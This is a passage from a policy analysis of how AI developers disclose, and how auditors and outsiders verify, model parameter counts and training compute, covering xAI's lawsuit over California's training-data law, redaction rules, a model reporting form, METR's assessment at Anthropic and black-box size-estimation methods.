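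Some people worry more about foreign rivals. A state-backed laboratory could learn from a published compute figure how much compute it needs to reach a certain level of ability. A model's release already shows that the level is attainable, but the compute figure adds information that could be useful to a rival if the model is a new frontier model. Delaying publication at least partly answers this objection too.

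Parameter counts are a poor guide to risk. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, but o3 was far more capable. A small, heavily trained model can be more dangerous than a large one, and headlines about parameter counts could lead people to assume the opposite. This is a good argument against putting the count on a consumer label. It is a weaker argument against reporting the count to a regulator, who needs it to identify the model and check the compute figure, and who will have test results to judge the risk.

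The best compromise seems to be publishing parameter counts in bands at release and exact figures after a delay. The regulator and auditors would see the exact figures from the start. The top bands should be narrower than the EU's, for instance 1–3 trillion, 3–10 trillion and more than 10 trillion.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Any American rule that makes developers publish such figures will probably be challenged in court. The leading case concerns AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the training data for generative AI models released since 2022. The summary must address at least twelve topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and the number of data points, which developers may give in general ranges.

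xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued on 29 December 2025 to block California's AI training data law. The next day it published a brief disclosure and argued that full compliance would require more. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment; compels speech, in breach of the First; and is too vague.

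Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports, but found xAI's complaint too general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted before the ruling that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepted those as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show that its own disclosure would be more damaging.

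The speech argument came closer to succeeding. Courts review laws that affect speech at different levels of strictness. Few laws survive strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial public interest and a law that advances it directly without going further than necessary. Rational-basis review, the most lenient, requires little more than a reasonable purpose. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI product to use, and applied the intermediate test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but did not find it likely, as an injunction requires.

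xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A broad ruling in its favour could undermine the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as well, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes its brief in the case, argues for a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and recall that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could look inside it. That is a strong argument for disclosing data. It doesn't carry over to parameter counts, which would have revealed nothing of the kind.

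The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge to AB 2013 at the hearing on 18 November and cited the court's recent decisions on drug-price and climate disclosure (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

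The Ninth Circuit's climate decision of 9 November may be the best available guide to what a state can make an AI developer publish. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court blocked requirements to report emissions from elsewhere in the supply chain, which concern other companies' conduct, and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, which it regarded as subjective and ideological.

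By analogy, a requirement to report parameter and compute counts should be fairly easy to defend, since they are facts about a developer's own operations. California would still have to tie them to some commercial decision, such as a customer's choice of model or an investor's purchase of shares. A requirement to report the compute used to make synthetic data that the developer bought looks more vulnerable. So do the summaries of catastrophic risk that SB 53 already requires, because they involve judgement. A court might distinguish them from the climate reports because the summaries describe tests of a product. Even so, parameter and compute counts, which the state laws leave out, may be easier to defend than the written summaries those laws require.

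Confidential filing avoids much of this legal risk. Bernal's reasoning distinguishes a duty to inform the public from a duty to report to the government, and a trade secret keeps most of its value if the regulator does not disclose it. Sokhansanj adds that a claim for compensation depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. It therefore helps xAI that AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, and a rule on parameter counts would be safer if it applied only to models whose training begins after it takes effect.

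### What a developer may black out

A broad redaction rule can leave a required field empty. California lets a frontier developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If the legislature added the parameter count to the transparency report without narrowing the redaction rule, developers who already keep theirs secret would have grounds to redact it.

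H.R. 8094 is stricter. A company could redact what is necessary to protect its own security, the model's security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, and it would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. Trade secrets are not on the list, so a company could not withhold its compute figure merely because competitors would like to know it. A thief who has reached the server can see the size of the model file, which weakens any claim a company might make that disclosing the parameter count helps thieves by telling them how large a file to look for.

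The bill's weakness is that it allows the same redactions in information submitted to the FTC. Security is a good reason to keep a detail off a public website, but a much weaker one for keeping it from the regulator, especially since the bill already lets the FTC receive some information without publishing it. Unlike California's law, the bill also doesn't require developers to keep the original, so the redacted text might no longer exist when somebody asks for it. Both problems would be easy to fix by allowing redactions only in the public version and requiring developers to file the complete version with the regulator.

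### A model form

The form below combines the EU's precision with California's public report and adds the missing fields. "First use" means release or the first substantial internal use, whichever comes sooner, so that a company can't delay the report by using its best model only internally. The developer revises the figures after any 10% change and whenever a model crosses a threshold.

| Field | Precision | When filed | Regulator | Auditor | Public |
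|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Two significant figures, with an error range and the method | Within two weeks of the estimate, and before training starts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model name and parent models | Exact | Before training, confirmed at first use | Yes | Yes | At release |
| Versions, with a hash of each set of weights | Every version released or used internally | First use, then quarterly | Yes | Yes | Names of released versions |
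| Total and active parameters | Three significant figures each | First use | Yes | Yes | Bands at release, figures after two years |
| Actual training compute, split by stage | Two significant figures, with an error range and the method | First use | Yes | Yes | Band at release, total after two years |
| Training tokens, split by stage | Two significant figures | First use | Yes | Yes | Total after two years |
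| Chip-hours by type of chip, and measured utilisation | Two significant figures | First use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of research compute used by AI systems | Nearest ten percentage points, with the method | Quarterly | Yes | Yes | Yearly average across the industry |
| Capability tests | Scores, with the tools and budget used | First use, and after each retest | Yes | Yes | At release, without details that would aid misuse |
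| Risk assessment | Full text and a summary | First use, then quarterly while in internal use | Yes | Yes | Summary at release |
| Redactions from the public version | Place and reason for each | With the public version | Full text | Full text | Place and reason |

A developer below the threshold for heavier duties could file only the first two rows, which would fit on one page. The training tokens, active parameters and compute become public together because anyone with two of these figures could roughly calculate the third.

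## How an auditor can check a report against company records

Training a large model leaves records throughout the company, including the model's weights, training logs, and bills for chips and electricity. An auditor who can see these records can check most of the figures on a reporting form, most easily the parameter count. The auditor will find it much harder to establish that the developer has shown them everything.

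### Counting the stored parameters

The auditor starts with the model's configuration file, a short text file that describes its design. For DeepSeek-V3, the file gives a layer width of 7,168, an inner width of 2,048 for each expert and a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, so its size is

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44.0 million parameters

Each of the two vocabulary tables has 129,280 × 7,168 parameters, or about 927 million. Calculating the size of every part this way and adding the results gives the 671 billion that DeepSeek reports.

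Anyone can edit a configuration file, so the auditor also counts the weights. In common formats, a weight file begins with an index that lists every table of numbers, its dimensions and its precision. The auditor multiplies the dimensions of each table and adds up the results. This requires only the index, so the weights never have to leave the developer's computers. If the index left out any tables, the file would be larger than the listed tables could account for.

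This count proves the size of the file the developer handed over, but a dishonest developer could hand over an older or smaller model than the one customers use. The auditor should therefore choose which copy to examine, preferably one that is answering live requests. Comparing the file's hash with the working copy's may not work, because developers often split the working copy across many chips or reduce its precision. A more practical test is to run the same prompts through the model in the file and the public service, then compare the probabilities they give to each next token.

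The configuration file also gives the number of experts the model uses for each token, which the auditor needs for the active parameter count. A developer can change that setting after training, so the auditor has to calculate training compute using the value in the training records, even if the finished model uses fewer experts.

### Tokens and chip-hours from the logs

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the software adjusts the weights. The training log normally records the step number, the time, the batch size and the loss, so the auditor can add up the batch sizes to find the number of training tokens. A run of 250,000 steps with 60 million tokens each would total 15 trillion tokens.

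The software also regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights at that moment. The auditor can load a few checkpoints and test whether they produce the losses in the log. For a stronger test, the auditor can restart training from one checkpoint and see whether the resulting weights are close to those in the next. Inventing a log that passed these tests would be far harder than changing a total in a spreadsheet.

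An auditor can calculate chip-hours from the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. These records show when each job started and stopped and how many chips it used.

These logs can all be genuine and still be incomplete. A developer may do pre-training on one cluster, reinforcement learning on another, and synthetic data generation on a third. If it leaves out the logs from one of them, the auditor's total will be too low. Checkpoints help to expose a missing stage because each one develops from the one before. Training starts from random numbers, so if the earliest checkpoint can already write good code, some training came before it. A rule could require developers to keep the first and last checkpoints of every stage until the audit is over. Generating synthetic data leaves no checkpoints, so the auditor also needs the logs of the models that generated it.

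### A consistency check on DeepSeek-V3

An auditor can compare the reported compute with what the chips could have done. Dividing the compute by the chip-seconds and the chip's peak speed gives the utilisation that the report implies:

U = C / (chip-seconds × H)

DeepSeek's technical report gives about 2.66 million H800 hours for pre-training, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H800's standard 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations a second. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so

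U = (3.3 × 10^24) / (9.6 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 0.35

That is well within the usual range of 20% to 60%. The table gives the result for the published figures and for four ways a report could misstate them.

| Figures in the report | Training compute | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| Total parameters in place of active ones | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 628% |
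| Half the tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% |
| Half the chip-hours | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 69% |
| Half the tokens and half the chip-hours | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |

The utilisation calculated from total parameters is impossible. Halving either the tokens or the chip-hours puts utilisation outside the usual range, which would justify some questions. Halving both gives exactly the same utilisation as the true figures. The check tests only whether the figures are consistent with each other, so a developer that understates all of them in proportion will pass.

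Low utilisation isn't necessarily suspicious. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, and its utilisation was only about 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, which is about twice the 16-bit peak.

Even without the token count, an auditor can use the chip-hours to calculate an upper limit on training. If DeepSeek's chips had run at their full 16-bit speed for the whole of pre-training, they would have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To exceed the threshold, the chips would have had to average more than half of their peak 8-bit speed. A regulator that trusted the chip-hours could therefore be fairly sure that V3's pre-training was below the threshold.

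### Invoices, power and accounts

To verify the reported chip-hours, the auditor needs records that the developer didn't write. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so 2.66 million chip-hours would take about 54 days of continuous use. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, they would cost $5.3 million. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 1.4 megawatts and use about 1.9 gigawatt-hours over the run. A developer that reported only half the chip-hours would have to explain why it had paid for another 27 days of computing.

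A cloud provider's invoice is better evidence than the developer's logs, since the provider and the developer would have to collude to falsify it. Financial auditors write directly to a client's bank to confirm the client's balance, and an AI auditor could do the same with cloud providers. If the developer owns its chips, the auditor can use purchase records, the hardware value recorded in its accounts and electricity bills.

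None of these records shows what the chips were doing, since a cluster can run up the same bill answering customers' questions as training a model. The records can also be incomplete, because a developer may buy computing through a subsidiary or contractor, or use a partner's cluster. The auditor should therefore start with the company's payments and trace them to clusters, rather than rely on the developer's list. The reporting rule should also cover affiliates and contractors, and require a senior officer to sign a complete list of the company's sources of computing power.

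### Looking for unreported runs

To find models the developer has not disclosed, the auditor compares the total chip-hours available to the company with the company's account of how they were used, including hours for serving customers, hours for research and idle hours. An unreported training run would be among the hours left unaccounted for, or recorded under a misleading label.

An auditor could check a report against the records that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of every workload, with its chip-hours and details such as the user, the type of chip and the model. The records are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development by measuring how much computing goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version of the scheme would not be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat,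 but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

A 6% error may be small enough for monitoring a slowdown, but it is too large to rule out a hidden training run. A company that runs 100,000 H100s for a year at 35% of their peak speed performs about 1.1 × 10^27 operations. If the 6% error applies to the whole total, it amounts to 6.6 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With a million chips, the error would also be several times the states' threshold of 10^26.

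The auditor therefore has to look at individual jobs as well as totals. At the same 35%, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips for 33 days. A single job of that size stands out in a scheduler's log, but the run is harder to spot if the developer split it into many smaller jobs or labelled it as something else. The auditor can group jobs by the weights they read and write to deal with both problems, because a long run has to pass its weights from one job to the next.

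An auditor can also interview staff. The engineers who maintain the clusters can say what the largest jobs of the year were, and the finance staff can say which clusters they paid for, even if neither group has seen the report. Their answers don't prove much without documents, but they can lead the auditor to records that the developer left out. A developer can limit what the auditor learns by choosing who speaks or by ruling out certain subjects, so the auditor should choose the interviewees. Employees will also need legal protection to speak freely.

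### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Office already has some of the powers needed for such an audit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation a provider must keep, which includes the parameter count and training compute, and any further information needed to assess compliance. This power covers every provider of a general-purpose model, so a company can't avoid questions by saying its model is below the threshold for systemic risk. This is an advantage of setting a lower threshold for basic documentation.

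If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. That wording is probably broad enough to cover the stored weights.

The AI Office's powers over data centres and staff are less clear. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which include systems that a company builds on its own model. Mondaq mentions no equivalent power over the models themselves. An inspection of a chatbot might turn up records about the model behind it, but it is uncertain whether the AI Office could open one for that purpose. It would mainly have to rely on written requests to get a model's training logs and invoices.

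The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, is likely to know when they received the requests. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Monday the 24th seems more likely.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked these companies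 to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

Neither set seems to have focused on parameter counts or training compute, so the EU's power to check a model's size remains largely untried. That is understandable, since the AI Office was starting with companies that had published nothing and with risks that were already causing concern.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Providers of general-purpose models can also be fined for ignoring a request.

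### Audits under the state laws

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires audits, which begin in 2028. An auditor who checked only the published report would have no parameter count or compute total to verify. The audits also won't reach a developer that wrongly calculates its compute as below the threshold, because it will believe, or claim, that the law doesn't apply to it.

A state could let its regulator order a limited audit of any developer with enough chips to exceed the reporting threshold. The auditor would check only the compute total, which is much less work than a full review of the company's safety practices.

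*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, is named after California's approach. So far, California has developed the trust part of that approach further than the verification part. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to do the checking, and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

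There are few such people, and they change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Governments need people with this experience, but an audit regime would need rules on how soon auditors can work for a company they have examined.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

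METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is some of the best evidence of what outsiders can learn inside a leading laboratory. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, staff numbers and the history of improvements in chip utilisation, according to its summary quoted by thezvi. METR also held about 15 interviews.

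It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 was also plausible. It also concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Outsiders could not have established this, because public estimates had typically overstated the compute used for Claude models.

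METR also identified four unreleased models that the public knew nothing about. Three finished training between July and October 2026, and the other was from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic gave METR only their codenames. An auditor looking for gaps in a report would need to find runs like these.

METR also used private documents to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written internally. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was therefore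 close to the truth, but readers could not see how near the figure was to 2. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

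#### How far the access went

METR's work was closer to an expert review than to the audit described above. Anthropic staff collected much of the data, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. The interviews excluded some topics. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. METR's summary list includes training compute but no invoices or power records to check it against. METR may well have had good reason to believe the figures, since it was asking how fast Anthropic was moving and the company had little to gain from exaggerating that. A developer telling a regulator that its compute was just below a threshold would have a stronger motive to mislead, so an auditor would need the underlying records.

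The company could also change the scope of the audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The reason may have been innocent, but a company with a legal duty to report should not be able to cancel part of its audit.

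#### Redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't test the conclusions against it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

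Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair reason not to publish a training method, but a poor one for withholding the evidence from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. No regulator was involved, however. Thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the company for the full report.

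On 15 October, while this assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate, broader arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and "certain model architecture details". This is a clear improvement for most safety questions, but it may change little for an audit of a model's size, because a parameter count is an architecture detail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to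 publish.

A mandatory audit could avoid this problem by separating the figures from the auditor's opinion of them. The regulator would receive the unredacted report. The public would receive a short statement about each figure, for example that the auditor had traced the reported training compute to company records and found it accurate to within 10%. The developer would have no good reason to redact this statement, because it would not reveal the figure to competitors.

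The law would also have to give the auditor access. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it uses free tokens from the company and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor appointed under a statute could criticise a developer without risking its access to later records.

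## How outsiders can estimate the size of an undisclosed model

Researchers, journalists and regulators that don't yet have legal grounds to demand a company's records can estimate the size of a closed model using only its public service. They can ask the model questions, time its answers and look at its price. The quality of the answers, their speed and the price all depend partly on the number of parameters. Researchers call this a black-box estimate because it requires no access to the model's weights or the company's records.

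### Counting obscure facts

Outsiders can estimate a minimum size for an undisclosed model from the number of obscure facts it can recall. A model can't deduce the founding year of a small museum, for example, so it has to store the year in its parameters. Picking one year out of 500 takes about nine bits of information. Experiments suggest that models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing the year takes about two to five parameters.

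Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turns this into a quiz. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on subjects such as founding years and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. After dropping 89 ambiguous or wrong questions, Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of their size:

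A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + b

Li fits a line relating models' scores, measured as the share of correct answers, to the logarithm of their total parameter counts. On this line, a model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Li estimates the size of a closed model by finding the point on the line that matches its score. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in score. One percentage point changes it by about 16%, and ten points change it more than fourfold.

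To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. A few errors were much larger. The method estimated Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at 18 billion, and Nemotron-70B at 490 billion.

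For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%, so the method estimates the total count. This difference would make sense if such models store their facts across all their experts.

Ordinary exams would work less well as a measure of size because training methods keep improving. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rise by about two points a month among models of the same size. Li found no detectable improvement at a given size on the obscure facts across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, so a calibration based on older models should still work for newer ones.

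#### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, removed 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, corrected a mismatch between the paper and its code, and reran the analysis. Their estimate was about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

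The mismatch was in the scoring of wrong answers, for which the first version deducted points. Small models often guess on hard questions, so their scores on the hardest tiers should have been negative, but the code set negative tier scores to zero. This flattened the line relating size to score, which raised the size estimates for the highest-scoring models.

In a reply to their post, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper and its code in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The reply listed results under different scoring rules and sets of calibration models, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Two of the scoring rules fitted the open models about equally well, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.92, but gave estimates of 3.1 trillion and 8.3 trillion, so a good fit to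 models of known size evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for an undisclosed one.

The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. That interval is probably too narrow. Only two sizes of calibration model have a trillion parameters or more (about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion), so estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond the data.

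### Reciting famous texts

Nearly every large model has seen *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution many times in training, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures how often a model correctly predicts the next word in extracts from 37 such texts. Four obscure texts serve as a baseline for the model's general skill at prediction. A statistical technique condenses the results into a single index, z, and the estimated size is

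N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

in billions of parameters. Nikolić fitted this curve to 19 dense models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, with an R² of 0.95. When he left out each model in turn, every estimate came within a factor of two of the true size.

Mixture-of-experts models did not fit the pattern. For the six test models whose names include both total and active parameter counts, every estimate fell between the two. Nikolić therefore reports only a lower bound on the total for any model that might be a mixture of experts. The bound is either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms, whichever is higher.

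According to the paper, the bound was below the true size for all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. However, the paper appears to have the wrong size for one of them. It lists Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion, but Microsoft built it on a Mistral model with 141 billion, so the bound of 151 billion is too high. The bound still held for the other 15 models, but it isn't guaranteed to be below the true size.

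### Output patterns and response time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method for estimating a model's dimensions without testing what it knows. NightVision first estimates the model's width, d, which is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The model calculates the probability of every possible next token from the last of these lists. However many probabilities an outsider collects, the number of independent patterns among them can't be much greater than d, so counting the patterns gives an estimate of d.

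NightVision then uses response time to estimate the number of layers, L. For long inputs, the time is roughly

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where ℓ is the length of the input, and β and α are constants measured on open models. Width and depth together give the parameter count, if the model has a standard design. With the paper's default proportions, which come from Llama 3 8B, the formula is approximately

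P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, which gives the correct answer of 8.0 billion.

The formula has no term for the number of experts. For DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives about 43 billion parameters even if the outsider knows the width and depth exactly. The true total is 671 billion. The estimate happens to be close to the active count of 37 billion, but the method does not guarantee this.

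Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models, none with more than 30 billion parameters. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models above 3 billion parameters, their parameter estimates were off by about 53% on average when they supplied an accurate width, and by about 65% when they used their own estimate of the width. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%. They did not test the timing step on mixture-of-experts models in live deployments or on varied serving systems, which are the conditions a regulator would face.

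The method also requires a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. It works only if the service reveals the probability of each token it produces. Providers removed more informative outputs after researchers used them to measure models' widths in 2024, and they could remove these probabilities too.

### Price and speed

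The oldest approach starts from the cost of running a model. To write one token for one user, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory. The top speed is therefore

tokens per second ≤ (K × B) / (A × s)

where K is the number of chips, B is how many bytes each can read per second, A is the number of active parameters and s is the number of bytes each parameter takes up. An NVIDIA H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a model writes 100 tokens a second on eight H100s and each parameter takes up one byte, it has at most 268 billion active parameters. On sixteen chips the limit would be 536 billion.

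Outsiders rarely know how many chips a model runs on, at what precision, or how many users share those chips. Some providers also increase speed without changing the large model's size by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Li puts the acknowledged uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. Nikolić considers them unreliable because they depend heavily on assumptions about hardware and pricing.

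Another problem with inferring size from price is that companies can change the price without changing the model's size. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain as Opus 4.0* attributes the high price of the early Opus 4 models to a shortage of suitable hardware. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with version 4.5. If the post's guess is right, the parameter count stayed the same, and anyone who inferred size from price would have wrongly concluded that the model had shrunk.

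Price and speed mainly reflect the active count, although the total still matters because the provider has to pay for enough memory to hold all the experts. An outsider who combined this method with the obscure-facts quiz could roughly estimate both counts.

### Estimates for named models

The table gives published estimates for some closed models, in trillions of parameters, along with the few figures that developers have disclosed.

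| Model | Li's estimate | 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 | Not tested | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 | Not tested | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.68–6.9 | 0.11 | None |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.62–6.3 | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.50–5.1 | 0.43 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 | 0.33–3.4 | 0.11 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.24–2.5 | 0.41 | None |
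| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.19–1.9 | Not tested | More than 1 |

Elon Musk told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. If he is right, Li's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are about a third too low. Alibaba said when it released Qwen3-Max that the model had more than a trillion parameters, so Li's estimate for that model is at least 39% too low. Both developers' figures are compatible with Li's intervals, but each interval covers a tenfold range, so this is a fairly easy test to pass.

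The two methods disagree about which models are larger. Li's central estimate is higher for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Nikolić's curve gives GPT-4.1 only 122 billion parameters and Opus 866 billion. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since a model can be far larger than its lower bound. OpenAI may train its models not to recite books, which could explain the disagreement, but outsiders can't check that either.

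Refusals can make the quiz underestimate a model's size. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Opus series, without extended reasoning, fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions decline to answer much more often when they are unsure, and the quiz counts a refusal as ignorance, so Li doesn't think the models shrank. Among earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in one hard tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimate for a cautious model is therefore closer to a lower bound.

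### What distorts each method

The cited research describes some of the effects in the table below, and the others follow from how the methods work. "High" means the estimate would exceed the true size.

| | Obscure facts | Famous texts | Output patterns and timing | Price and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it estimates | Total | Minimum for the total | Total, for standard dense models | Mainly active |
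| Distillation | High or low, depending on what the larger model taught | Low, if training left out the texts | Little effect | Little effect |
| Quantisation | Slightly low | Slightly low | Low, if the chips run faster | Low |
| Retrieval (looking up documents before answering) | High | High | High, because of the delay | High |
| Changed training data | High or low | Low, if the developer removed the texts | Little effect | Little effect |
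| Frequent refusals | Low | Low | Little effect | Little effect |
| Deliberate slowing | No effect | No effect | High | High |

The effect of distillation is the least certain of these. In the discussion under Sturb and LawrenceC's post, one reader suspected that a small model trained on a larger one's answers would appear larger than it is. Another replied that a small model has no room for the extra facts, however it learns them. That seems right for a model that already stores as many facts as it can, but one with spare capacity could still learn more from a good larger model's answers than from ordinary web text.

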